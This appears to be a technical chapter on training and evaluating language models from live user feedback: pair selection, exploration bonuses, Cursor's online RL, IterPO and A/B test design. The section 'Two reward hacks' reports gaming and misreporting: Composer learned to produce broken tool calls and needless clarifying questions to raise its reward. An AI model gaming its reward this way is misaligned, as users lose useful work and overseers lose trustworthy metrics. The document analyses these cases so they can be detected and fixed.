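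When the options are individual responses instead of model variants, no pair comes up twice, so the learner needs a reward model to generalise from one prompt to the next. Researchers call this problem a contextual dueling bandit. An algorithm that minimises regret may still collect poor training data, because it ends up comparing strong responses with each other.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared rules for choosing pairs. They had 30 models answer each prompt, used a language model to judge the responses, and trained the same model with DPO on each rule's dataset. Random pairs raised the average score across four benchmarks by 0.046. Two regret-minimising rules raised it by only 0.016 and 0.023, while two new rules that selected pairs with a large predicted gap in quality raised it by 0.120 and 0.127. With the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs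 did better than 60,000 random ones.

This seems to contradict the argument against showing pairs whose winner is predictable. The likely explanation is that DPO learns directly from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses, so a clear contrast helps even when the winner is predictable. When the team trained reward models on the same data, random pairs came much closer to the new rules, with a gain of 0.278 compared with 0.312 and 0.339 for the new rules. To get such large gaps in live comparisons, a company would have to show users deliberately weak responses.

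### "Efficient Exploration at Scale"

The strongest evidence for choosing pairs by uncertainty comes from a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Asghari and colleagues. They started with a Gemma 9B model that had been instruction-tuned but not trained with RLHF. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects from writing to mathematics, plus two separate sets of 1,000 prompts, one for adjusting settings and one for the final evaluation.

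The paper compares offline, periodic and fully online RLHF with a fourth algorithm, information-directed exploration, which updates after every batch as online RLHF does but also selects the pairs. For the two online algorithms, one batch went like this:

1. The current policy wrote 16 responses to each of the 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. Online RLHF picked one pair at random. Information-directed exploration picked the pair whose outcome was most uncertain.
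3. A simulated user chose between the two responses, and the 64 choices updated the reward model.
4. The policy learned from the pair the simulated user had seen and from the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.
5. The policy wrote 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts and learned from the reward model's scores alone.

To measure uncertainty, the team added an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each network combines a part with random weights that never change and a part that learns from the choices. The random parts make the networks' predictions differ, and training brings the predictions together only where data are plentiful.

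The algorithm picks the pair for which the predicted chance of winning varies most across the ensemble. This is better than picking the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the pair is a known toss-up and the variance is zero. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and one user's choice is strong evidence against half of the networks.

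Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoids the collapse but loses some of the gain. The team instead added a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal. In the earlier example of two apologies, the signals were +0.23 and −0.23. With a nudge of 0.02, they would become +0.25 and −0.21, so they would no longer cancel, and training would slightly favour the responses the policy already writes. With the nudge, performance kept improving without a lower learning rate.

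RLHF with information-directed exploration needed a tenth as many choices as offline RLHF. Periodic and ordinary online RLHF also did much better than offline RLHF, so selecting which pairs to show accounts for only part of the gain.

All of these choices came from a simulated user, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. It converted the scores of the two responses into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, then picked one at random using that probability. Its behavior therefore matched the learning algorithm's assumptions about people exactly, with no fatigue and no habit of picking the left-hand response. The same simulator also determined the final win rates, so a response that it scored higher but people didn't prefer would have counted as an improvement.

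The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain, but this is an extrapolation. The team fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rates and extended both. On the extended curves, one million choices with exploration give the same win rate as one billion with offline RLHF. The offline experiment stopped at 200,000 choices, so its curve was extended to 5,000 times that number. A small error in its slope would greatly change the projected gain.

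### Exploration bonuses

Picking the best of 120 pairs works only if the policy writes something worth learning about. If it has nearly stopped writing a certain kind of response, because of a few unlucky early comparisons, the samples won't include one. An exploration bonus tackles this by changing the policy itself. Training then maximises

fit to past choices + α × bonus

where the bonus is larger for responses whose quality is uncertain, and α sets how much exploring counts.

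In data-dependent exploration for preference optimisation (DEPO), published in May 2026, Zhang, Tang and colleagues calculate the uncertainty from past comparisons. They represent each response by 512 numbers taken from the model's internal state and describe a pair by the difference, ψ. A matrix V adds up the differences from all past pairs, and the uncertainty of a new pair is proportional to

√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

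The uncertainty is large when few past pairs differed in the same way. In the simplest case, 99 earlier comparisons of pairs that differed in that way reduce it to a tenth of its starting value.

The team trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, using a reward model to supply the preferences. On general prompts, DEPO reached a win rate of 92.8%, compared with 91.2% for plain DPO and 91.6% and 92.4% for two earlier bonus methods. Its lead over the better bonus method is within the reported margin of error. The gain was larger in an experiment with programming problems, where the program that passed more tests was preferred. On problems of medium difficulty, DEPO solved 18.8% and plain DPO 14.5%.

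Doubling the bonus strength α from its best value lowered the win rate on general prompts from 92.8% to 89.6%, below plain DPO. Exploration can also cause temporary harm. On a set of difficult science questions, every method's score fell in the second round, and three of the four, including DEPO, partly recovered in the third. In a live product, users would have been using the second-round model. A bonus also affects more users than pair selection does, because it changes the policy's ordinary responses as well as those in comparisons.

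### Random pairs as a competitor

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from selecting pairs rather than drawing them at random. They trained four models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO. One version used random pairs, and the other took the prompts on which the model was least certain and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap between the two responses. Win rates were about the same, but each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 20 times as long. Selection did help Gemma-2B, which sometimes collapsed when trained on random pairs.

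*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports the opposite for reward models. On Anthropic's preference data, its selection method beat random sampling and four other rules at each of three labeling budgets. The test was how well the resulting reward model picked the best of eight responses, as scored by two other reward models.

The results may differ partly because the selection rules differed and partly because the available responses did. Oh and colleagues selected among samples from a single model, which were probably similar in quality, while Melikidze and colleagues drew on 30 models. Asghari and colleagues also sampled from one model, but they chose pairs by disagreement within an ensemble, a rule that Oh and colleagues did not test. A team should therefore use random pairs by default and adopt a selection rule only if it does better than random pairs in a test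 on the team's own traffic.

### What changes with real users

Bad responses are riskier to show to users than to paid annotators, because users may act on them. A sensible compromise is to show the current model's best response beside an exploratory one. The user then always has a good response to choose, which keeps weak regret low. Dong and colleagues describe a similar setup, in which a "main agent" gives the best guess so far and an "enhancer" explores where uncertainty is greatest while staying close to the main agent. Pairing two exploratory responses may be more informative, but the user may then have no good response to choose.

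Sampling 16 responses to show two also takes extra compute. If a product answers a million prompts a day and runs comparisons on 1% of them, it has to generate 160,000 responses for those 10,000 prompts, which raises the total number of responses generated per day by 15%. The user may have to wait until all 16 are ready.

The team cannot choose the prompts either. Meta asked its annotators for more complex prompts as Llama 3 improved, but a team working with live users can only choose which of their prompts get a comparison. If it favours prompts on which the reward model is unsure, the preference data will over-represent unusual requests and provide little information about typical ones. The team should select some comparisons at random and reserve them for measurement. For the rest, it should log the probability with which it selected each prompt and pair, partly because ordinary statistical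 tests can give misleading results on data collected this way.

Users also miss differences between responses. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the responses are about equally good from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce choices close to 50–50. If one of two functions has a bug that nobody notices in half a minute, the ensemble's predictions will converge on 50% after enough clicks, and the selection rule will treat the pair as a settled tie. In Xing's model, halving users' attention quadruples the number of choices needed to detect a difference. Better pair selection can't make up for that, but running the code's tests and showing users the results might.

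Safety filters have to cover every response a user could see, including exploratory ones. Harmful responses are rare in most preference data, so an ensemble's scores for them may differ widely, and a rule that selects for disagreement will then tend to pick them. The product should filter all 16 samples before it selects a pair, and skip exploration on subjects such as medication or self-harm. The reward model will then learn little about harmful responses from live users, so the team has to get those judgements from trained annotators. Even when exploration is harmless, users may not have agreed to it.

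## How live feedback updates the model

To update a model's weights from users' reactions, the team can train a reward model on the logged reactions and optimise the policy against it. It can also update the policy directly on each reaction, or wait until whole conversations have ended and learn which messages led to good outcomes. The choice depends mostly on how much feedback the product gets and how soon it arrives.

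### Training a reward model on the logs

The most familiar method is ordinary RLHF with users in place of annotators, as when Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions. The reward model generalises from each reaction to responses no user has seen. The team can also examine the new policy before releasing it to users.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for the optimisation step. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses. Each response's advantage, which determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages it, is its reward minus the group's average. If four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies trivial differences. Two responses that score 0.50 and 0.51 then get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two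 that score 0 and 1. Cursor's research team dropped the division for this reason, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Dropping it also makes sense for live feedback, because a reward model trained on noisy reactions will often produce meaningless differences of 0.01.

The shopping site Taobao uses this approach every day. A language model writes the search queries that its homepage recommends before the user has typed anything. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng et al., 2026) describes how a second model, which already ranks the recommendations in production, predicts the chance that a user will click on each query. That prediction becomes part of the language model's reward. Because click probabilities are tiny, the team multiplies them by a constant, then caps the result so that a few extreme predictions can't dominate the training. Each query in a list gets its own reward, so a weak query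 doesn't lower the reward for a good one.

A click model needs a lot of clicks, and a new product has few. In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier system that relied on more than 20 million interaction records. They also warn that optimising for clicks can favour suggestions that look attractive but don't help. For a new shopping assistant at Alibaba, they used the few available clicks only for initial training, in which the model learned to imitate sets of suggestions where a user had clicked at least one. A larger language model then scored each suggestion on whether the assistant could answer it, whether it was factually plausible and whether it added information. The reward was the product of the three scores, so a zero on any of them made the reward zero.

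Live traffic still helped, because it supplied the prompts. The team trained on the conversations in which the model's own suggestions varied most in quality. This raised the share of test prompts for which every suggestion passed all three criteria from 76.9% to 86.1%, compared with 81.6% when training on all the unclicked conversations. In a live comparison with a version trained by GRPO, the new version raised an engagement measure called ChatPV by 6.81% and orders by 8.47%, though the paper gives no margins of error for either. This approach is reasonable for a small product, but the rewards come from a language model's ratings and not from users.

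### Cursor Tab: rewarding the policy directly

Cursor Tab predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that the model runs on every user action, more than 400 million times a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model should suggest nothing when the code doesn't contain enough information to predict what the programmer will do next.

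A separate filter can handle this. In 2022 GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, used a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If its score fell below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so the team gave it a reward based on what users did. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

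0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. A model that maximises this reward will show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A team that prefers another threshold t can set the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code. Without a term for size, completing one word would earn the same reward as completing ten lines.

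The method for raising the average reward is a policy gradient. In its basic form,

gradient of the average reward = E[reward × ∇ log π(a | s)]

where s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. An acceptance moves the weights in that direction, and a rejection moves them a third as far in the opposite direction. Showing nothing has a reward of zero and causes no change by itself. It still becomes more common where suggestions keep failing, because making those suggestions less likely leaves more probability for the alternatives. There is no reward model here, since the user's reaction is the reward.

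The formula averages over the actions of the policy that the team is updating, so the samples have to be fresh. Suppose the old version showed suggestion A 90% of the time and suggestion B 10% of the time in some situation, while the updated version shows each half the time. The old log contains nine A's for every B. The team could correct for this by giving each B a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each A a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. But in a log of 100 cases, ten B's would then carry half of the total weight, which makes the estimate much noisier. With long responses, the weights can become extremely large.

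Cursor avoids the correction by deploying the new version and collecting new reactions to it. At the time of the post, releasing a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. If traffic were spread evenly over the day, 25 to 33 million requests would arrive in that time.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79 and benefit from 21 fewer interruptions.

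That is close to what an ideal filter could do. If Cursor had only removed 21% of the suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, the accept rate would have risen by 1/0.79 − 1, or 27%. Any real filter also removes some suggestions that users would have accepted, so the training must have either improved some suggestions or made the model remarkably good at withholding bad ones. The two published figures aren't enough to determine which. Cursor also doesn't say how it compared the models or how precise the figures are.

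Tab suits this route unusually well because users give clear feedback within seconds and there are hundreds of millions of requests a day. Chat users mostly react in words, and reducing a complaint to a number loses its content. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that keeps more of that content. The model is given the user's next message alongside the original response, which shifts the probabilities it assigns to different wordings. It is then trained towards those shifted probabilities without the message in view. This needs neither a reward model nor preference labels. The method improved scores on standard tests of instruction-following, but the researchers trained on logged WildChat conversations, so nobody has yet shown that it stays stable when the updated model is redeployed to users.

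### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor later applied live training to Composer, the model behind its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. SpaceX has since bought the company for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build in December 2026.

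Most of Composer's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions. These reproduce the computer well, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate. Live training avoids this problem by learning from real users. In each cycle, the team collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint, converts users' behaviour into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues note that the signal is still noisy and needs large batches, and that older data would add to the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

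They report three results from A/B tests of a live-trained Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (the user's waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but the post gives no sample sizes, confidence intervals or starting rates. If the changes are relative and 7% of turns drew a dissatisfied message, as in Google's logs, a 3.13% reduction would bring that to about 6.8%. Faster responses may account for some of that drop, since people complain less when they wait less. The first two measures are also close to the behaviour that Cursor trains on, so they are stronger evidence that training changed that behaviour than that programmers got better software.

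Cursor still relies heavily on simulation. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. It also trained the model on written feedback about individual turns, using a method similar to the one tested on WildChat.

### Two reward hacks

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Composer's live training produced two clear cases.

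Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, presumably because it looked like corrupted data. As a result, training made broken tool calls more common on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Suppose that success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a genuine attempt at a hard task succeeds one time in five. The expected reward for trying is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A discarded example has no effect on training, which amounts to a reward of zero, and zero is better than −0.6. Training therefore made genuine attempts less likely, and some of their probability shifted to broken calls. Tab learned when to show nothing through the same mechanism, but in Composer's case the effect was unintended. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

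The other hack involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, but asking a question instead carried no such penalty. Composer began asking questions when an edit was risky. Some of this was desirable, since an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, which Cursor doesn't specify, Composer could always do better by asking more questions. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share of edits.

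This hack can inflate a standard measure, the share of edits that users keep. Suppose Composer makes 100 edits and users keep 80. If it asks questions instead of making the 30 riskiest edits, 15 of which users would have kept, it makes 70 edits and users keep 65. The share kept rises from 80% to 93%, but users get 15 fewer useful edits. A gain of 2.28% in edits kept is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the number of edits changed.

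Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model could exploit every step from data collection to the reward formula. They argue that it also makes reward hacking easier to detect. A model that exploits the reward in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and will notice. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model.

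The last point is true but doesn't help much, because reward hacking happens only when the reward fails to capture what users want. The rest of the argument is partly right, because users provide a check that a simulation lacks. A programmer who keeps getting pointless questions will complain or leave. But that annoyance changes the model only if it is reflected in the reward, and otherwise someone at the company has to notice it. People caught the problem with clarifying questions because they were watching a chart of how often Composer made edits and knew what it should look like. Both hacks were also visible to users. Live users are a good defence against hacks that annoy them, but a poor one against hacks they don't notice, such as hidden bugs, or may enjoy, such as flattery.

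### Learning from whole conversations

Some outcomes, such as whether a customer's problem was solved, are known only at the end of a conversation, so the team has to work out which of the model's messages contributed to them. Training usually avoids this problem by having the model generate many complete conversations, but someone has to answer each of the model's messages. Real users aren't available during a training run, and good simulated users are difficult to build.

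Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, a paper by researchers at Meta and Columbia University, offer a way to use only logged conversations. Their method, IterPO, proceeds in rounds:

1. The team deploys the current policy and logs complete conversations with their outcomes.
2. For each of the model's messages, it calculates the return, the reward that followed. Later rewards count for less.
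3. It trains a model to predict this return from the conversation so far and the message. The result is called a Q-function.
4. It runs ordinary single-turn GRPO on the policy, with the Q-function as the reward model.
5. It deploys the new policy and starts again.

Suppose the model sends four messages and the customer then buys something, for a reward of 1. With the paper's discount of 0.9 per turn, the four messages have returns of 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. One conversation is weak evidence of which message mattered. From thousands of conversations, the Q-function can learn that customers who receive a certain kind of reply in a certain situation tend to buy.

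Unlike a normal reward model, the Q-function estimates the eventual outcome if the model sends this message now and the old policy writes all the later ones. But the new policy will write those later messages, so it isn't obvious that choosing messages by this estimate improves the whole conversation.

The argument works by switching policies one message at a time. If the old policy solves 50% of problems, using the new policy for only the first message might raise this to, say, 55%. The Q-function measures this case, where the old policy writes the remaining messages. The new policy then writes the second message as well. Whatever the customer replies, that message has an expected score at least as high as the old policy's, so the result can't fall below 55%. Repeating this to the end of the conversation shows that using the new policy throughout does at least as well as using the old one.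 Jiang and colleagues prove that this holds from any starting point if the new policy's average score is at least as high as the old policy's in every situation.

The guarantee assumes an accurate Q-function, but in practice the team estimates it from the old policy's messages. If that policy nearly always opens with the same question, the logs contain almost no information about other openings. Jiang and colleagues suggest instructing the model to vary its tone, length and use of emojis at random while it collects data. The conversations then come from a different policy than the one the Q-function should describe, so the team needs a statistical correction. They also advise against taking many improvement steps on the same data, because the policy soon writes messages unlike any in the logs.

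IterPO fits well with A/B testing because it works in rounds. In each round, the new policy stays frozen in its arm for days or weeks while the company measures an outcome such as purchases. The company then uses the same conversations to train the next version.

The paper has no results from real users, however. In its experiments, two copies of a seven-billion-parameter language model negotiated with each other, and only one was trained. The experiments covered six kinds of negotiation and ran for four rounds of 400 conversations each. The scores below, from scenarios not used in training, combine the quality of the deal with how quickly the agent reached it.

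| Negotiation | Starting model | GRPO on single turns | Best other method | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Agreeing a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

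IterPO came first in five of the six. Its lead over single-turn training is negligible when selling an item, where only the price is negotiated, and largest when dividing books, hats and balls and when agreeing on a joint project. An early message can do more to determine the final deal in the last two cases, so we would expect this pattern if crediting messages for later outcomes helps.

Real deployments would be harder. A simulated buyer almost always either agrees to a deal or refuses one, and Jiang and colleagues found that the starting model has to reach enough agreements to learn from. If 1% of a shop's conversations end in a purchase, 400 conversations contain about four purchases. The choice of outcome matters more than the algorithm. In two of the negotiations, the trained agents revealed their own priorities less often and made more use of what the other side had told them. This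 is good bargaining, but a company that trained a sales assistant this way would be training it to bargain against its customers.

### How often to update

Feedback can go stale because the policy no longer writes the kinds of responses in the logs, or because users' preferences have changed since they reacted. Lanchantin and colleagues tested only the first cause.

At Taobao, Xu and colleagues retrained the click model each day on the latest interactions and then trained the language model against it. In a ten-day A/B test, click-through rate was consistently higher with daily updates, which also raised a page-view measure called PVR. The paper shows these results only in a chart, without margins of error. Orders rose 10.31% in a separate 30-day test, but that test measured the effect of the whole system, not of daily updating.

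This result may not generalise far, for two reasons. First, shoppers' interests change with the weather and the week's promotions, whereas people's preferences for a clear explanation probably change slowly. Second, Taobao's click model also ranks the recommendations, so a policy trained on yesterday's click model writes queries that the ranking system is more likely to show, which may explain some of the gain in page views.

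*SalesLoop* (2026) reports the longest live test among these cases, for a system that ranks leads for sales staff and keeps learning from which leads convert. Over 160 days in two Chinese provinces, conversions were 4.7% higher than in the control group in one province (p = 0.047) and 8.7% higher in the other (p = 0.002). The first result only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05. Because the system kept changing during the test, the figures measure the value of running the loop rather than the quality of any one version. That is the right measure for a company deciding whether to run such a loop, but it doesn't show how often to update the system.

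The delay before feedback arrives sets a practical limit on live updating. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of an edit, so a five-hour update cycle works. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for hours at a time, which will make feedback rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. If a useful signal takes three days to arrive, a model on a five-hour cycle will have changed 14 times by then. Training only on the feedback that has come in so far is a poor solution because it favours short tasks and quick reactions.

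For most products, a daily or weekly update cycle is a sensible start. A team can then test the schedule as Taobao did, by giving one arm a frozen model and the other a model that keeps updating. A faster cycle is justified only if the updating model does clearly better.

### Checks before each release

Each cycle can produce a worse model, so each needs a check that doesn't depend on the reward. Cursor's checks include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the median task requires changes to 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and the task descriptions are much shorter than in those benchmarks, as real requests tend to be. Private tasks are also less likely to have leaked into the training data. The weakness of CursorBench is that Cursor's engineers may not work like its customers.

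Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before can miss a slow decline. At one release every five hours, a model could go through 144 versions in a month. If each version were 0.1% worse at something than the one before, no single comparison would detect it, but the total loss would be about 13%. The team should also compare every candidate with a fixed older version.

Test scores won't reveal every change in behaviour. During Composer 2's simulated training, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. The researchers watched for such habits and added rewards to correct them. A team with a live loop should also monitor each version's behaviour, including how often it edits, asks a question, makes a failed tool call or declines to answer. It should also record how many training examples the pipeline discards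 and why. Such a record might have exposed Composer's broken tool calls early. Cursor separately tests how the model handles ambiguous requests, and that test could also help detect needless questions.

The checks also need to be compared with live results. Sun and colleagues found that across three groups in their live experiment, the versions that scored higher on their quality test also did better with users. Their automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 90.4% of 500 sampled suggestions. Three groups are too few to establish a reliable relationship between test scores and live results, but a team that records both for every release will gradually learn which of its tests predict how well a version does with users.

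A team that replaces its checkpoint every five hours can't run a two-week A/B test on each one. It can instead run the automatic checks on every checkpoint, release each one to a small share of users first, and return to the previous version if complaints or failures rise sharply. Every few weeks, it can freeze a recent checkpoint and run a full A/B test against an older one.

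## How to assign users to model variants

Before a team tests a frozen checkpoint against the version people already use, it has to choose whether to randomise by response, conversation or person. Of the decisions the team makes before the test starts, this choice of unit most limits what it can learn.

### Hypothesis, decision rule and variant

The team first writes down what it expects to change and what it will do with each possible result, because once it has seen the data it will be tempted to find a reason to release whatever it has built. For a coding assistant, the hypothesis might be that the new model will increase the number of edits per user that are still in the code a week later. The decision rule might be to release the new model if the confidence interval for that increase lies above zero and no guardrail metric has worsened by more than its limit. The rule should also cover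 a result near zero, because a model that is no better may still be worth releasing if it costs half as much to run.

The team then defines each variant, including its weights, settings, system prompt, tools, safety filters, hardware and what happens when a request fails. Suppose the new model times out on 2% of requests and the software sends those to the old model instead. The users who made those requests still belong to the new model's arm, because the company would release the fallback too. Excluding them would remove the hardest requests from only one arm.

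### Responses, conversations or users

Randomising by response means choosing a variant at random each time the model answers. This gives the most data and suits products where each response stands alone. In a conversation, though, each reply depends on the earlier ones. If the new model misreads a request and the old model writes the next reply, the user's complaint may count against the old model. With an even split between two variants, one variant writes every reply in only about 6% of five-reply conversations (2 × (1/2)⁵), and the rest contain a mixture that the company will never release.

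Randomising by conversation solves that problem, but one conversation can affect the next. Some chat products store notes about past conversations and add them to later prompts, so one variant's notes would influence the other's answers. Someone who gets two wrong answers about tax from the new model may also stop asking either model about tax. With a 50/50 split, 99.8% of users will have used both variants after ten conversations, so the company can't measure whether either one brings people back.

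Randomising by user avoids these problems and is usually the right choice for a chatbot or coding assistant. It gives less precise estimates, however, because a user who writes 100 messages counts as one unit rather than 100. When one user's variant can affect another user's results, it is better to assign whole projects or customer companies. For example, programmers on the same project edit the same files, so one person's variant changes the code that a colleague's variant works with.

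The software usually combines the user's ID with the name of the test and turns the result into a random-looking number from 0 to 99. Users with numbers from 0 to 79, for example, get one variant, and the rest get the other. The same person then gets the same variant at every login. Without the test's name in the calculation, the same people would get the new variant in every test, and the effects of one test would carry over into the next. People who use the product without logging in may get different variants on their phone and laptop, which tends to make the measured difference between variants smaller than the true one.

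### The main metric and the guardrails

If the software assigns users, the main metric should be an average over all users in an arm, including those who did nothing. The number of edits kept per user meets this requirement, but the share of edits kept doesn't, because a variant can raise it by making fewer edits, as Composer did when it asked questions instead.

Guardrail metrics track outcomes that may get worse when a variant improves the main metric, such as waiting time, failed requests, refusals, complaints and reports of harmful responses. Each needs a limit. Suppose 7% of responses currently draw a dissatisfied follow-up and the team will accept up to 7.2%. The new variant's rate is 7.1%, with a confidence interval from 6.8% to 7.4%. The rise isn't statistically significant, but the rate could still be above 7.2%, so the variant hasn't passed. Blocking only variants that cause a statistically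 significant decline would give the team an incentive to run small tests, which are less likely to detect one.

Too many guardrails make false alarms likely. If a team has 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless variant has a 64% chance of tripping at least one. A few guardrails should be able to block a release, and the rest should only prompt someone to investigate.

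*A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs and tunes A/B tests at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The system treats guardrails as hard limits when it proposes a change, but when it compares results, it adds up the gains in the main metrics and subtracts a weighted penalty for any guardrail losses. With a penalty weight of 2, a 5% gain in sales would outweigh a 1% fall in a guardrail metric. This scoring is reasonable for deciding what to try next, but a hard limit is safer for deciding what to release, because under a penalty a large enough gain can outweigh any amount of harm.

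### A/A tests and the ramp-up

In an A/A test, both arms get the same model, so any difference beyond chance must come from a fault in the assignment, the logging or the statistics. A single A/A test is a weak check, because even a sound system produces a significant difference 5% of the time at the 5% significance level. A better check is to take old logs, split the users at random several hundred times, and count how often the two halves differ significantly. If they differ in 15% of the splits instead of about 5%, a likely cause is that the analysis treats several messages from one user as independent.

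The real test then starts with a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and grows in stages to 20% or 50%. The early stages limit how many users are affected by crashes and serious failures, but they are usually too small to detect modest gains.

Pooling data from stages that split users differently can make identical variants appear to differ. Suppose two identical variants each satisfy 80% of users on weekdays and 60% at weekends. The new variant gets 1% of 100,000 weekday users and half of 100,000 weekend users, and the old variant gets the rest. Nearly all of the new variant's users are weekend users, so its overall satisfaction rate is 60.4%, compared with 73.3% for the old variant. The team should calculate the difference within each stage, or use only data from the last stage.

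### The Taobao Live test

In 2026 Taobao tested a new system for the digital avatars that present products and answer viewers' questions aloud on its live-streaming service. The old system used ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. The new one put the model in a "harness", a set of instructions, tools and automatic checks that staff can edit without retraining the model.

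Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness*, report that the platform assigned 80% of users to the old system and 20% to the new one. The arms contained 1,581,494 and 395,276 visitors, or 1,976,770 in total. Anyone can check these counts for a faulty split:

- Expected number in the larger arm: 0.8 × 1,976,770 = 1,581,416
- Standard error: √(1,976,770 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 562
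- z = (1,581,494 − 1,581,416) / 562 ≈ 0.14

A gap of 0.14 standard errors is well within chance, so the split looks sound. With this many visitors, the check is sensitive to even small losses. If the new system had crashed for one visitor in 200 before the log recorded them, z would have been about 3. Losing those visitors matters because they probably had the worst experience.

Visitors in the new arm viewed 0.91% more product pages on average. The experiment platform marked the result as significantly positive on one day, but Sun, Lin and colleagues had no p-value or confidence interval to report and don't say how long the test ran. The result is encouraging but not strong evidence of a lasting gain.

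They also caution that the test compared two complete systems, so it can't show whether any gain came from the model, the harness or how the software routes requests. Their offline tests suggest that both the harness and the training could matter. Switching from ReAct to the tuned harness, with the model fixed, raised accuracy on 482 questions from 80% to 93%. Training a smaller model, with the harness fixed, raised its average score on another set from 80.3 to 94.8. A four-arm test that ran the old and new models with both ReAct and the tuned harness would separate the two effects. The two-arm test is enough for a company that only wants to know whether to switch systems.

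The unit of assignment is a more serious concern. Everyone in a live room hears the avatar's replies. If a room contains visitors from both arms, those assigned to the old system also hear the new system's answers, and the measured difference shrinks. Sun, Lin and colleagues don't explain how the platform kept the arms apart. Assigning each room to a single arm would have reduced the problem.

### What each kind of comparison can detect

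The same team also ran a side-by-side comparison on 100 real requests. An annotator who didn't know which system had written which reply preferred the new one 35 times and the old one once, with 64 ties. Such a lopsided result would almost never occur by chance. The annotator said the new system had understood the viewer's message more accurately in 12 of the 35 cases and produced more reliable output in 8.

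That detail would be hard to get from separate arms, because each viewer sees only one reply. The 64 ties may also partly explain the small live effect, since the annotator saw no difference in quality on most requests.

But the side-by-side comparison couldn't show whether viewers would look at more products, because the annotator wasn't shopping. Only separate arms can measure that, or effects that build up over weeks, such as those of memory and habit. It makes sense to compare responses side by side first, drop variants that clearly lose, and run the slower A/B test on the rest.

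### Latency

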